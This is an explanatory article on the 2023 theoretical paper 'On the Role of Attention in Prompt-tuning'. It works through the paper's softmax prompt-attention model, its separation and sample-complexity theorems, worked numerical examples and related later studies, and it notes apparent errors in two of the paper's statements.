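# "On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning" by Oymak, Rawat, Soltanolkotabi and Thrampoulidis

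## Prompt-tuning and the simplified model the paper studies

*On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) is a theoretical paper about prompt-tuning, which adapts a large pretrained neural network to a new task by training a few extra input vectors while the network's own weights stay fixed. Its authors, with their 2023 affiliations, are Samet Oymak (University of Michigan and University of California, Riverside), Ankit Singh Rawat (Google Research, New York), Mahdi Soltanolkotabi (University of Southern California) and Christos Thrampoulidis (University of British Columbia). They presented a version with two theoretical results in its abstract at ME-FoMo, a workshop on foundation models at the ICLR 2023 conference. The version later published in the proceedings of ICML 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, added a third result, an exact error formula for the case where the right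 prompt is already known.

"On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning" asks two questions. The first is how prompt-tuning compares in expressive power with fine-tuning, which trains the network's own weights, and whether prompt-tuning can ever do better. Expressive power means what a model can represent when its parameters take their best values. The second question is how softmax, the function that sets the weights inside attention, helps a trained prompt find the informative parts of an input, and what it contributes to learning from limited data. To prove theorems about these questions, the paper reduces the network to one attention layer and the prompt to one vector.

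### Tokens, self-attention and softmax

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a language model, a token represents a word or a piece of one. In an image model, it can represent a small square patch of the picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer classifies images well when it receives them as a sequence of such patches. The input X is a matrix whose rows are the T tokens, each consisting of d numbers.

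Attention is the step that passes information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes it with queries, keys and values. The layer computes these three vectors for each token by multiplying the token by three trained matrices. The dot product of a query and a key is a score. Softmax turns one query's scores into weights, and the output for that query is the weighted sum of the values. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so T tokens give T outputs.

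Softmax exponentiates every score, then divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after division 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 raises the first weight to 0.95. Scaling up the scores therefore concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, even though their order stays the same. A weight is zero only if its score is minus infinity. Vaswani and colleagues use that score to hide some tokens from others, which is called masking.

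It saves symbols later to write M for the query matrix times the transposed key matrix. The score of token xⱼ for the query of token xᵢ is then xᵢᵀMxⱼ, and the layer's weights are softmax(XMXᵀ), with softmax acting on each row separately. (Vaswani and colleagues also divide the scores by a constant, which the 2023 paper leaves out.)

### Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning

Users normally steer a language model with a written prompt. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) replaced the written prompt with a short sequence of trainable vectors, which need not match any word in the vocabulary. They placed these vectors in front of the embedded input to the language model T5 and trained them by gradient descent on labelled examples, without changing the model's own weights. According to Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language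 Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, a written prompt typically has room for fewer than 50 examples, while a trained prompt can condense thousands or millions.

Prompt-tuning can adapt a model with 11 billion parameters by training only five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 20,480 numbers in total. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, small prompt-tuned models did worse than fully fine-tuned ones, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single trained vector gave strong results, so the one-vector prompt in the paper's theory is less artificial than it sounds.

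In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained vectors placed before the sequence at every layer of the network, where later tokens attend to them as "virtual tokens". Prefix-tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and performed nearly as well at turning data tables into text but somewhat worse at summarising news articles. Training the vectors directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

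Oymak and colleagues called prompt-tuning an emerging strategy in 2023, but it has since lost ground. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) reports that it has trouble converging and depends heavily on the starting values and learning rate. According to *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), it typically does worse than LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank corrections to the weight matrices. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the use of prefix-tuning on modern language models has fallen sharply. The mechanism is still worth understanding, but few practitioners would now pick either method by default.

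### From a prompt to prompt-attention

The derivation starts from a frozen self-attention layer. A frozen matrix of coefficients U combines its T outputs into one number:

y_pre = ⟨U, softmax(XMXᵀ)X⟩

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up". The value matrix has disappeared because U can absorb it.

Prompt-tuning appends a prompt vector p to the input as an extra token. Ordinarily, p would supply a query, a key and a value like every other token, and each token's output would then contain some share of the prompt's value. Oymak and colleagues mask the prompt from the keys, so it supplies only a query and no token attends to it. This departs from usual practice, which matters for any comparison with fine-tuning, but it simplifies the algebra because the T original outputs don't change. The prompt adds one output, a weighted average of the input tokens in which token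 xₜ has the score pᵀMxₜ.

Give the new output its own prediction head, a vector w, and the whole prediction splits into two terms:

y = ⟨w, Xᵀ softmax(Xq)⟩ + y_pre, where q = Mᵀp

The authors drop y_pre, which the prompt cannot affect, and study the rest under the name prompt-attention:

f(X) = ⟨w, Xᵀ softmax(Xq)⟩

The vector Xq contains the dot product of each token with q. Softmax turns these dot products into weights, and multiplying Xᵀ by the weights gives a weighted average of the tokens. Finally, w maps this average to a number whose sign is the predicted label. The order of the tokens does not affect the output.

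Strictly, q is the prompt p after the frozen matrix M has acted on it. The paper assumes that the query and key matrices have full rank, so M is invertible and every q corresponds to some p. This allows it to call q the prompt and ignore the pretrained weights. The full-rank assumption is an idealisation. In the original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, each attention head maps 512-dimensional tokens to 64-dimensional queries and keys, so the vectors q available to a single head fill only a 64-dimensional subspace. A pretrained head may therefore be unable to pick out the direction a task needs, and the simplified model cannot represent this limitation.

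The head w is trained too, which Oymak and colleagues say in a footnote adds little overhead. With one prompt vector, this brings the number of trainable parameters to 2d. Training the head adds to the method of Lester and colleagues, who deliberately used no task-specific output layer. The setup is closer to P-Tuning v2, a variant that Li and colleagues describe as combining trained vectors at every layer with a simple classification head.

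The formula has uses outside prompting. Oymak and colleagues note that some pre-transformer sequence models used attention of much the same form, with a trainable vector in place of q. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023), Tarzanagh, Li, Oymak and colleagues analyse nearly the same function and treat attention as a way to select tokens.

### The contextual mixture model

Whether selection helps depends on the data. The paper assumes a particular distribution, the contextual mixture model, in which each input has a label y of +1 or −1, equally likely, and T tokens of two kinds:

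- relevant token: xₜ = q* + y w*
- irrelevant token: xₜ = −δ^q q* − δ^w y w* + zₜ

The context vector q* is the same in every relevant token, whatever the label. The label vector w* is added with the sign of y, so it reveals the label. Their lengths are Q and W. The fraction ζ of the T tokens that are relevant is the same for every input, but the positions of those tokens are arbitrary, and an adversary may even choose them.

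In an irrelevant token, zₜ is random noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. δ^q and δ^w are random but bounded, and all irrelevant tokens of one input share them. Since δ^q is never negative, an irrelevant token, apart from noise, either points away from the context vector or is neutral towards it. δ^w can have either sign, and irrelevant tokens point towards the wrong label when it is positive and the right one when it is negative. The paper mostly uses two special cases. The core dataset model sets both δ's to zero, so irrelevant tokens are pure noise, and the discrete dataset model keeps the δ's and removes the noise.

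The paper illustrates the model with photographs that each show several birds of one species against a background. The task is to tell which of two species the birds are. The tokens are image patches. The features that mark a patch as "bird" are the context, which both species share, and the features that distinguish the species are the label information. A prompt aligned with q* would pick out bird patches of either species. This setup favors the method in one respect, because relevant tokens contain no noise and so all bird patches in a photograph are identical.

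The correlation ρ = ⟨q*, w*⟩/(QW) is the cosine of the angle between q* and w*. If ρ = 0, the context has no component along the label vector and cannot disturb the prediction. Otherwise, applying w* to a relevant token gives yW² + ρQW, which has the right sign for both labels only if |ρ| < W/Q. Oymak et al. assume this inequality throughout their analysis of training. With Q = 2 and W = 1, the angle must be between 60 and 120 degrees.

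### Three baselines and a worked example

Oymak and colleagues compare prompt-attention with three other models. Average pooling gives every token the weight 1/T and applies a linear classifier:

f(X) = (1/T) Σₜ ⟨w, xₜ⟩

This is what prompt-attention becomes when q = 0. Linear attention keeps the prompt but uses the raw scores as weights, without exponentiating or normalising them:

f(X) = ⟨w, XᵀXq⟩/T

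Self-attention with a linear head has no prompt. Every token supplies a query, and training can choose both M and U freely:

f(X) = (1/T)⟨U, softmax(XMXᵀ)X⟩

In a simpler version, U applies the same vector u to each of the T outputs. The paper uses this third model to represent fine-tuning in its theory, and the separation theorem compares prompt-attention with it and with linear attention.

A small example shows how the models differ. The label is +1, q* = (2, 0), w* = (0, 1), and only one of the four tokens, (2, 1), is relevant. The other three, (0.3, −0.8), (−0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, −0.9), are pure noise. So ζ = 1/4 and ρ = 0. A token's second coordinate is its component in the label direction. The head w equals w*, so each model's output is that component.

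Averaging gives (1 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.9)/4 = −0.075, the wrong sign. The relevant token contributed +0.25, and the noise outweighed it with −0.325. Prompt-attention with q = (2, 0) proceeds as follows:

| Token | Score | Exponential | Softmax weight | Weight × label component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), relevant | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.941 | +0.941 |
| (0.3, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.031 | −0.025 |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.006 | +0.003 |
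| (0.1, −0.9) | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.021 | −0.019 |

The relevant token gets about 94% of the attention weight, and the output is about +0.90. Doubling the prompt to (4, 0) would raise that share to 99.8%. If the label were −1 and the noise the same, the relevant token would be (2, −1). The prompt would still give it a score of 4, so the weights would not change, and the head would output −0.98.

Linear attention also classifies this input correctly. Dividing the scores by four gives its weights, 1, 0.15, −0.25 and 0.05, and its output is +0.735. The third weight is negative, which cannot happen with softmax, so the third token's contribution is added with its sign flipped.

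For self-attention, the answer depends on M. If we set M to the identity matrix as an illustration, the relevant token's query gives +0.98 in the label direction, while the queries of the three noise tokens give −0.44, +0.02 and −0.54. The mean is about +0.005, barely on the correct side of zero. A trained M could do much better on these four tokens, but three of the four queries would still come from noise.

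## Where softmax prompt-attention succeeds and the alternatives fail

In the four-token example, linear attention and self-attention both got the right sign. In Theorem 1, Oymak and colleagues construct data on which each must make mistakes, whatever its parameters, while prompt-attention makes none. The theorem covers only expressive power, not training or the amount of data.

The theorem uses the discrete dataset model. Without noise, every relevant token in an input is x_R = q* + y w*, and every irrelevant token is −δ^q q* − δ^w y w*. The problem is difficult because δ = (δ^q, δ^w) changes from input to input.

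### Why the irrelevant tokens have to vary

If δ never changed, average pooling would almost always be enough. Oymak and colleagues show this in their Observation 1. As the head they take w*′, the part of w* at right angles to q*, so that the context vector cannot affect the output. Average pooling then gives

y f(X) = W²(1 − ρ²)[ζ − (1 − ζ)δ^w]

A positive value means a correct prediction. The bracket does not depend on the label, so with a single δ the model is either always right or always wrong, and if it is always wrong, flipping the sign of the head fixes this. For example, with ζ = 0.4 and δ^w = 3, the bracket is −1.4, and the head −w*′ classifies everything correctly. The exception is δ^w = ζ/(1 − ζ), which is 0.67 here, where the contributions of the two kinds of token cancel.

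This can fail when δ takes two values. Suppose δ is (0, 0) for half the inputs and (3, 3) for the other half. The average token is then 0.4x_R in the first half and −1.4x_R in the second. A linear classifier that classifies one half correctly misclassifies the other, so its accuracy is 50%.

### Prompt-attention: a long enough prompt

A prompt solves the problem if it gives the relevant tokens sufficiently higher scores. Oymak and colleagues choose q = Γq*′, where q*′ is the part of q* at right angles to w* and Γ is a scale factor. A relevant token scores ΓQ²(1 − ρ²) and an irrelevant one −δ^q ΓQ²(1 − ρ²). With the head w*′, the prediction is correct when

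ζ exp(ΓQ²(1 − ρ²)) > δ^w (1 − ζ) exp(−δ^q ΓQ²(1 − ρ²))

The left side is the pull of the relevant tokens towards the right label. The right side is the pull of the irrelevant tokens towards the wrong one, and it is largest when δ^q = 0 and δ^w equals C, the bound on its absolute value. Prompt-attention is therefore perfect once

Γ > log(C(1/ζ − 1)) / (Q²(1 − ρ²))

With ζ = 0.4, C = 3, Q = 2 and ρ = 0, the threshold is log(4.5)/4, or about 0.38. Raising C to 3,000 increases the threshold only to 2.10, because it grows logarithmically with C.

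Softmax prompt-attention's success here depends heavily on the assumption δ^q ≥ 0, which rules out irrelevant tokens that point further along the context vector than relevant ones (δ^q below −1). If the data contained such tokens, the same prompt would select them instead of the relevant ones.

### Pooled self-attention: every token supplies a query

For self-attention, the theorem sets δ to (0, 0) or (Δ, Δ) with equal probability. In the second case, every irrelevant token is −Δx_R, a negative multiple of the relevant one. The output for each query is then a multiple of x_R regardless of the attention weights, and pooling averages these multiples. Every score is s, −Δs or Δ²s, where s = x_Rᵀ M x_R, so the matrix M affects the attention weights only through s.

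Take ζ = 0.4 and Δ = 3. If s is large and positive, tokens attend to others like themselves. The relevant queries return about x_R and the irrelevant ones about −3x_R, so the average is 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 times x_R. If s is large and negative, tokens attend to their opposites, and the average is −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6 times x_R. Values of s in between also give a negative average. But when δ = (0, 0), the average is always a positive multiple of x_R. No head can classify both cases correctly, so accuracy is exactly 50%.

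Oymak and colleagues state that this happens for every Δ above 1/(1 − ζ)², but a calculation from their formulas shows that this threshold is too low when relevant tokens are rare. Suppose one token in ten is relevant and Δ = 2, which is above the stated threshold of 1.23, and take M to be minus the identity, with Q = 2, W = 1 and ρ = 0. When δ = (2, 2), the nine irrelevant queries return almost exactly x_R and the relevant query returns −2x_R, so the average is 0.7x_R. When δ = (0, 0), the average is about 0.09x_R. Both multiples are positive, so self-attention with the head w* classifies every input correctly.

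The error is in the inequality that caps the weight an irrelevant token can give to each relevant token at 1/((1 − ζ)T). An irrelevant token that attends only to the ζT relevant ones gives each of them 1/(ζT), which is larger than this cap when ζ is below one half. With the correct cap, the same argument works if Δ also exceeds 1/(ζ(1 − ζ)), which is 11.1 in this example. The separation still holds, but on sparse data it requires much larger irrelevant tokens than the theorem states. At ζ = 0.4, the original threshold of 2.78 is still sufficient.

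### Linear attention: negative scores reverse good evidence

For linear attention, the theorem sets δ to (0, 0) or (Δ, −Δ). In the second case an irrelevant token is −Δq* + Δy w*, which points towards the correct label. But a prompt aligned with q* gives this token a negative score, so linear attention flips its contribution towards the wrong label, as it did with the third token of the four-token example.

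For an arbitrary head and prompt, the output splits into two parts:

y f(X) = [ζ + (1 − ζ)δ^q δ^w]A + yB

When δ = (Δ, −Δ), the bracket is ζ − (1 − ζ)Δ², which is negative once Δ exceeds √(ζ/(1 − ζ)). Since A depends only on the head and prompt, the first part then has the right sign for at most one of the two values of δ. B varies with δ but keeps the same sign on this data, so yB helps one label and hurts the other. At least one of the four equally likely combinations of label and δ is therefore misclassified, and accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

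Oymak and colleagues checked both failures in a simulation with ζ = 0.4, where the thresholds are 2.78 for self-attention and 0.82 for linear attention. They trained on 100 inputs, each with ten tokens of ten dimensions, for 100 passes of stochastic gradient descent, and took the median test accuracy of 20 trials. Self-attention had at least 50% error above its threshold, and linear attention had at least 25% above its own. With ζ = 0.4, the simulation could not show the problem with sparse data.

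### How much depends on the restrictions

The 50% result for self-attention assumes that the head treats all T outputs alike. For an unrestricted head U, which can treat each position differently, the theorem assumes an adversary who places the relevant tokens to cause mistakes for the given U and M. The adversary may choose the positions separately for each label and each δ. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an unrestricted head when the positions are random.

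Self-attention succeeds if its output head U can be chosen using the positions of the relevant tokens. In Lemma 17, Oymak and colleagues let U apply w*′ to the outputs at relevant positions and ignore the rest, with M a large enough multiple of the identity. The remaining queries all come from relevant tokens and select other relevant tokens, so accuracy is 100%. A fixed head could do this if the relevant tokens were always in the same positions. Prompt-attention doesn't need this information, because it has a single query and ignores token order. This is an advantage over one layer of self-attention, but far from a result about fine-tuning a whole network.

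Whether the simpler models fail also depends on the data. By the formulas above, each succeeds on data where another fails. When δ is (Δ, −Δ), the bracket for average pooling is ζ + (1 − ζ)Δ, which is always positive. When δ is (Δ, Δ), the bracket for linear attention is ζ + (1 − ζ)Δ², also positive, and a prompt along q*′ with the head w*′ makes B zero. The best possible accuracies for ζ = 0.4 and Δ = 3 are as follows.

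| Values of δ | Average pooling | Linear attention | Pooled self-attention | Prompt-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (3, 3) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| (0, 0) or (3, −3) | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Pooled self-attention solves the second data set because it becomes average pooling when M = 0. Linear attention cannot become average pooling because its weights are scores with no constant term. Adding a constant would raise its accuracy from 75% to 100%, so this part of the theorem depends as much on the missing constant as on the missing softmax.

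A constant term does not close the gap in general, though. Suppose the model can mix average pooling, with strength a, and linear attention, with strength b. Averaging y f over the two labels leaves

a[ζ − (1 − ζ)δ^w] + b[ζ + (1 − ζ)δ^q δ^w]

whatever the head and prompt are. If this is not positive for some δ, the model fails on at least one label. Now let ζ = 0.4 and let δ take three values:

- (0, 0) requires a + b > 0.
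- (3, 3) requires 5.8b > 1.4a.
- (10, −10) requires 6.4a > 59.6b.

The last two conditions require 0.24a < b < 0.11a. This is possible only if a is negative, but then b is negative too, which violates the first condition. The contradiction depends on the sizes of the values. With (3, −3) in place of (10, −10), a = 1 and b = 0.3 would satisfy all three conditions. The contradiction arises because the product δ^q δ^w grows faster than δ^w itself.

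One softmax prompt works for all three values. With q = q* = (2, 0) and w = w* = (0, 1), the output is 0.97y for the first value and practically y for the other two.

### Softmax and linear attention on noisy data

All of this concerns data without noise. For noisy data, the closest comparison is a related problem introduced in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024). The target is a number that depends on a single token, whose position changes from input to input. That token is the sum of a hidden direction k* and noise, while the other tokens are pure noise. The target is the dot product of the relevant token with a second hidden direction, v*, sometimes with further noise added. So k* corresponds to the context vector and v* to the label vector.

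Marion and colleagues start with a softmax predictor of the same form as prompt-attention, but they prove their theorems for a version that replaces softmax with erf, an S-shaped function that acts on each score separately. They make this change because softmax ties all the tokens together, which complicates the analysis. Given the true directions, the erf predictor approaches the lowest possible error as the dimension d grows, provided that the number of tokens grows more slowly than d and the scores are scaled suitably. The relevant token's score falls on the flat part of the curve, so that token gets a weight near one. The other tokens' scores stay near zero, and their small contributions largely cancel.

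Ordinary linear regression on all the tokens does badly. With ten tokens, a target variance of 0.5 and a uniformly random position, the paper's formula gives an error of 0.474, hardly better than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

Softmax has a clear advantage when the strength of the signal marking the relevant token is fixed at a value ν, as in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025). Erf succeeds without exponentiating or normalising, which seems to count against softmax being necessary, but Marion and colleagues shift the relevant token by √(d/2) along k*, so it becomes easier to recognise as d grows.

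Their linear attention gives each token the weight 1 + score, which includes the constant term that Oymak and colleagues left out. They compare the lowest error each model can reach with unlimited data. Softmax reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error possible for any predictor that knows k* and v* but not the relevant token's position. It does so because, given the input, the probability that a particular token is the relevant one is exactly a softmax of the tokens' scores along k*. The best prediction weights each token's value along v* by that probability, and softmax attention computes this prediction when its prompt is the right multiple of k*.

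Linear attention cannot match these weights. For T tokens, its lowest error is T(T − 1)/(T² + ν(T − 1)), scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With three tokens, this error is 0.21 at ν = 10 and 0.029 at ν = 100. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/ν, whereas softmax's error falls exponentially.

In a second version of the task, all tokens are drawn from the same distribution, and the relevant token is the one with the largest score along k*. Softmax can then reduce the error to zero for any number of tokens. For linear attention, the formula for the minimum error gives 0.43 with three tokens, 0.66 with ten and 0.93 with a hundred. Duranthon and colleagues derive these minima for parameters that keep the two hidden directions separate. They found other minima numerically when the directions mix, but these have higher error.

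They also tried to separate the two ingredients of softmax:

- An erf function with an added constant is nonlinear but does not normalise across tokens. It did worse when the number of tokens varied.
- A normalised softplus, log(1 + eˣ) divided by its total, coped with varying lengths but fell further behind softmax as inputs grew longer. It rises too slowly for one high score to outweigh many irrelevant tokens.

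Both came out between linear attention and softmax. So normalisation and exponential growth each contribute something.

The role of normalisation is easiest to see when ν = 0 and the tokens carry no information about the position. If the length is one, two or three with equal probability, linear attention has an error of 0.50 and softmax attention 0.39, because softmax adjusts its weights to the length. Oymak and colleagues' linear attention divides by T, so it would not have this particular problem if it had a constant term.

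Softmax keeps its advantage when data is limited. Duranthon and colleagues let the number of training examples N and the dimension D grow together at a fixed ratio, and predicted the test error with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They checked the predictions on inputs of three tokens, with √(ND) = 10,000, which at four examples per dimension gives 20,000 examples in 5,000 dimensions. They tuned each model's regularisation separately, choosing from 16 combinations by test error. Softmax had the lower error in every setting they tested. It no longer reached the best possible error for the available data, but the gap narrowed as the data increased.

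Experiments on language models fit these results. Duranthon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Alternatives to softmax attention that need less compute did about as well on general language tests but worse on retrieval, where the model must find one fact in a long text. This evidence is only suggestive, since those alternatives are more elaborate than the linear attention in the theorems.

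Whether softmax helps depends on the task. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies inputs with infinitely many tokens, drawn from several Gaussian clusters. For two classes with the same covariance, the best classifier is linear. A softmax head can represent it exactly, but its nonlinearity is redundant. Softmax does help with removing noise from a data point, because the model must infer which cluster the point came from before it can correct it. Two softmax heads remove the noise optimally, while linear attention falls well short with any number of heads because it weights the clusters by the same proportions for every point.

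## How gradient descent finds the relevant tokens, and how much data it needs

Theorem 1 shows that a good prompt exists, but not that training finds it. Oymak and colleagues therefore analyze the first few steps of gradient descent on prompt-attention, with both the prompt q and the head w starting at zero. They use the core dataset model (δ = 0), which has none of the misleading tokens in Theorem 1. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label.

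### Three gradient steps and a correction

The algorithm has four stages:

1. a step on w with a small step size η
2. a step on q with a large step size γ
3. a second step on w, using the new attention weights
4. a correction that removes a constant bias from the predictions.

Each stage uses a fresh batch of n examples, so the noise in a batch is independent of the parameters learned from earlier batches. This simplifies the proof, although practitioners normally reuse their data.

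The head w has to be updated first, because while w = 0 the output is zero for every prompt and changing q cannot reduce the loss. At q = 0, attention is average pooling, and the gradient for w is the average over inputs of y times the mean token. The mean token of an input is ζ(q* + y w*) plus noise, and multiplying by y gives ζ(y q* + w*) plus noise. Since the two labels are equally common, y q* averages to zero. With unlimited data, the head therefore becomes ηζw* (Lemma 1), which points in the right direction, although its norm is small.

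The second step uses this weak head to find the context vector q*, by raising the scores of tokens that would push the output towards the label. In an input labelled +1, those are the relevant tokens q* + w*, which have an above-average component along the head. In an input labelled −1, they are q* − w*, whose component is below average. Averaging over both labels cancels w* and leaves q*. Training thus finds the context vector from the input labels alone.

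Lemma 2 gives the exact result for unlimited data. With a = ηζ and noise variance σ², the new prompt is

q₁ = γa(ζ − ζ²)[W²(1 + aσ²/T − aζ(W² + ρ²Q²)) q* + ρQW(1 − 2aζW² − (1 + 2/T)aσ²) w*]

If ρ = 0 and the first bracket is positive, the prompt points exactly along q*. The bracket becomes negative if η is too large. The head from the first step then overshoots the targets of ±1, and the second step moves the prompt away from the relevant tokens to compensate. If ρ is not zero, the prompt also has a component along w*. A small η keeps this unwanted component at most |ρ| times as long as the q* component but does not remove it.

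Noise slightly strengthens the pull towards q*, because attending to relevant tokens also reduces noise in the output. The fraction of relevant tokens, ζ, matters much more. For a given η, the pull is roughly proportional to ζ²(1 − ζ), so it is about 90 times weaker at ζ = 0.01 than at ζ = 0.1. It also vanishes as ζ approaches 1, because there are then almost no irrelevant tokens to filter out.

The four-token example had ζ = 1/4, Q = 2, W = 1 and ρ = 0. With σ = 1 and η = 0.4, the first step gives the head 0.1w* and the second gives the prompt 0.019γq*. The second step therefore has to be large, with γ about 53, for the prompt to reach q*, which put 94% of the weight on the relevant token.

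### From a gap in scores to near-exclusive attention

Suppose each relevant token scores γB and each noise token scores at most γB/2. The gap between their scores is then at least γB/2, so each noise token gets at most exp(−γB/2) times the weight of a relevant one. With 50 relevant tokens and 450 noise tokens, a gap of 2 guarantees the relevant tokens 45% of the total weight, a gap of 5 guarantees 94%, and a gap of 10 guarantees 99.96%. Increasing γ therefore brings attention as close as desired to an even split among the relevant tokens.

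The attention output is then almost exactly q* + y w* instead of a diluted average, so the gradient in the third step is close to w*, no longer ζw*. Oymak and colleagues scale this gradient by η and replace the old head with it.

The new head may have a component along q*, which biases the prediction by the same constant for both labels. The average prediction on a fourth batch estimates this constant, and subtracting it removes the bias. Oymak et al. say this correction isn't necessary but makes the theorem simpler to state.

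### Theorems 2 and 3: the error and the sample size

For unlimited data, Theorem 2 bounds the share of misclassified inputs by

2T exp(−cα²Q²/σ²)

where c is an unspecified constant and αQ is a lower bound on a relevant token's score when the prompt is scaled to length one. If ρ = 0, α can be 1. With Q = 2, W = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the theorem's condition allows α up to 0.74, which cuts the exponent almost in half.

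The bound includes the factor T because a single high-scoring noise token can spoil the selection, and longer inputs contain more of them. For standard normal noise and a prompt along q*, the proof works with c = 1/8. With this value and T = 500, the bound falls below 100% only when Q exceeds 7.4.

Average pooling cannot achieve a similar exponential decrease in error. Its lowest possible error is Φ̄(r), where r = √(ζ²W²T/(1 − ζ)), and a stronger context does not reduce it. If W = 1 and ζ = 1/√T, this error stays near 16% for long inputs.

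Theorem 3 gives the same kind of bound for limited data, with σ fixed and α below 3/16. It requires αQ to be at least of order √log(nT), and n to be at least of order

d(Q/(ζW))⁴

up to logarithmic factors. With high probability over the training data, the prompt then gives nearly all the attention to relevant tokens, the attention output is close to q* + y w*, and the test error is at most 2T exp(−cα²Q²). (The theorem prints the second of these statements with its inequality reversed, which would make closeness rare. Lemma 11 in the appendix has the correct version.)

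The abstract's description of this sample size as near-optimal applies only to its growth with the dimension d. The model has 2d parameters, so a requirement proportional to d is about as good as one could expect. The other factor can be enormous, and it grows with Q, so a stronger context lowers the error bound but raises how much data the theorem requires.

### The simulation needed far less data

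Oymak and colleagues tested the algorithm on inputs of 500 tokens in 50 dimensions, with ζ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and standard normal noise. They set √T·W = 3, which makes W about 0.13, and trained on n = 10d = 500 examples. As they increased Q, prompt-attention's average error over 20 runs fell towards zero, while average pooling did poorly. They also plotted two reference versions of prompt-attention, one given the true q* and the other given both true vectors.

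At Q = 3, the factor (Q/(ζW))⁴ is about 2.5 billion, before constants and logarithms, but the simulation used 10 examples per dimension. The proof also assumes that W is at least of order one, which is doubtful when W = 0.13. The experiment supports the algorithm, but Theorem 3 does not explain why so few examples were enough.

For the first step, the proof requires n to exceed (Q/W)² and d/r², up to constants. At Q = 3 both are 500, which is also the number of examples in the simulation. The fourth power comes from the second step, where the useful part of the gradient is proportional to ηζ²W²Q. The proof sets η to order 1/Q² and compares the useful part with a sampling error of order Q√(d/n).

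This comparison looks too pessimistic. The gradient for q is zero when the head is zero, so for small η the sampling error should shrink with η, as the useful part does. The proof keeps η in the useful part but replaces it with a fixed constant in the error bound. A bound that kept η in both places would grow more slowly as ζW shrinks.

### Exact error when the context is known

Theorem 4 drops the hardest part of the problem by assuming that q* is known and only the head has to be learned. In return, it gives an exact formula instead of a bound with unknown constants. It assumes ρ = 0 and standard normal noise, and it takes T and d to infinity while n/d, Q and r remain bounded. With the best prompt, the error is

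Φ̄(e^{Q²/4} · r/√(1 + s)), where s = e^{−Q²/2}/((n/d)r²)

The context helps both at test time and during training. The factor e^{Q²/4} is the gain from attending to relevant tokens at test time. The term s accounts for the error in estimating the head from limited data, and it shrinks as Q grows because attention also reduces noise in the training examples.

For the simulation's parameters, r = 0.316, so average pooling has an error of at least 37.6%. The formula gives the following errors:

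| Q | n = 10d | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| 1 | 37.4% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.13% |

At Q = 0 there is no context to use, and the model is average pooling with a head learned from limited data. By Q = 3, limited data barely reduces performance.

These numbers are limits for very long inputs, not predictions for T = 500. The theorem requires T to be polynomially large in n, but the simulation has T = n. The formula also uses averages over the noise tokens, which depend mostly on tokens whose component along the context direction is near Q. At Q = 3, an input with 450 noise tokens has on average only 0.6 tokens with a component above 3, so these averages are unreliable.

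### Why the best prompt can be short

In Theorem 4, the best prompt has length Q/2, which means q = q*/2, whereas Theorem 3 uses a very long prompt. The difference depends on whether any noise tokens score higher than the relevant ones.

For a prompt of length τ along q*, the relevant tokens' contribution grows as e^{τQ}, while the standard deviation of the noise grows as e^{τ²}. Their ratio, e^{τQ − τ²}, is largest at τ = Q/2. At τ = Q it is back to 1, no better than average pooling, and beyond that it is worse. The ratio falls because Q is fixed while T grows without limit, so some noise tokens always have higher scores than the relevant ones, and attention concentrates on those noise tokens when τ is large.

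Theorem 3 avoids this by requiring Q to be large enough that the relevant tokens outscore all the noise tokens with high probability, so a longer prompt vector only helps. The simulation at Q = 3 lies between these cases. In about 46% of inputs, at least one of the 450 noise tokens scores above the relevant ones. With an extremely long prompt vector along q*, attention would select a noise token in those inputs and the predicted label would be random, giving an error of about 23% even with a perfect head.

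### Training to convergence on general data

Three steps are enough partly because this data separates neatly into signal and noise. Tarzanagh and colleagues call such assumptions stringent and study the same model trained to convergence on general data. They first fix the head and train only the prompt, using a loss that always decreases as the prediction becomes more correct, such as the logistic loss. A token's value is its component along the head, multiplied by the label.

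Tarzanagh and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent makes the prompt grow without limit while its direction approaches a max-margin solution. Given one chosen token from each training input, this solution is the shortest prompt that scores each chosen token at least 1 higher than every other token in its input. A support vector machine solves a similar problem to separate two classes. As the prompt grows, attention comes to select a single token from each input. This matches the long prompts of Theorem 3 rather than the finite length in Theorem 4.

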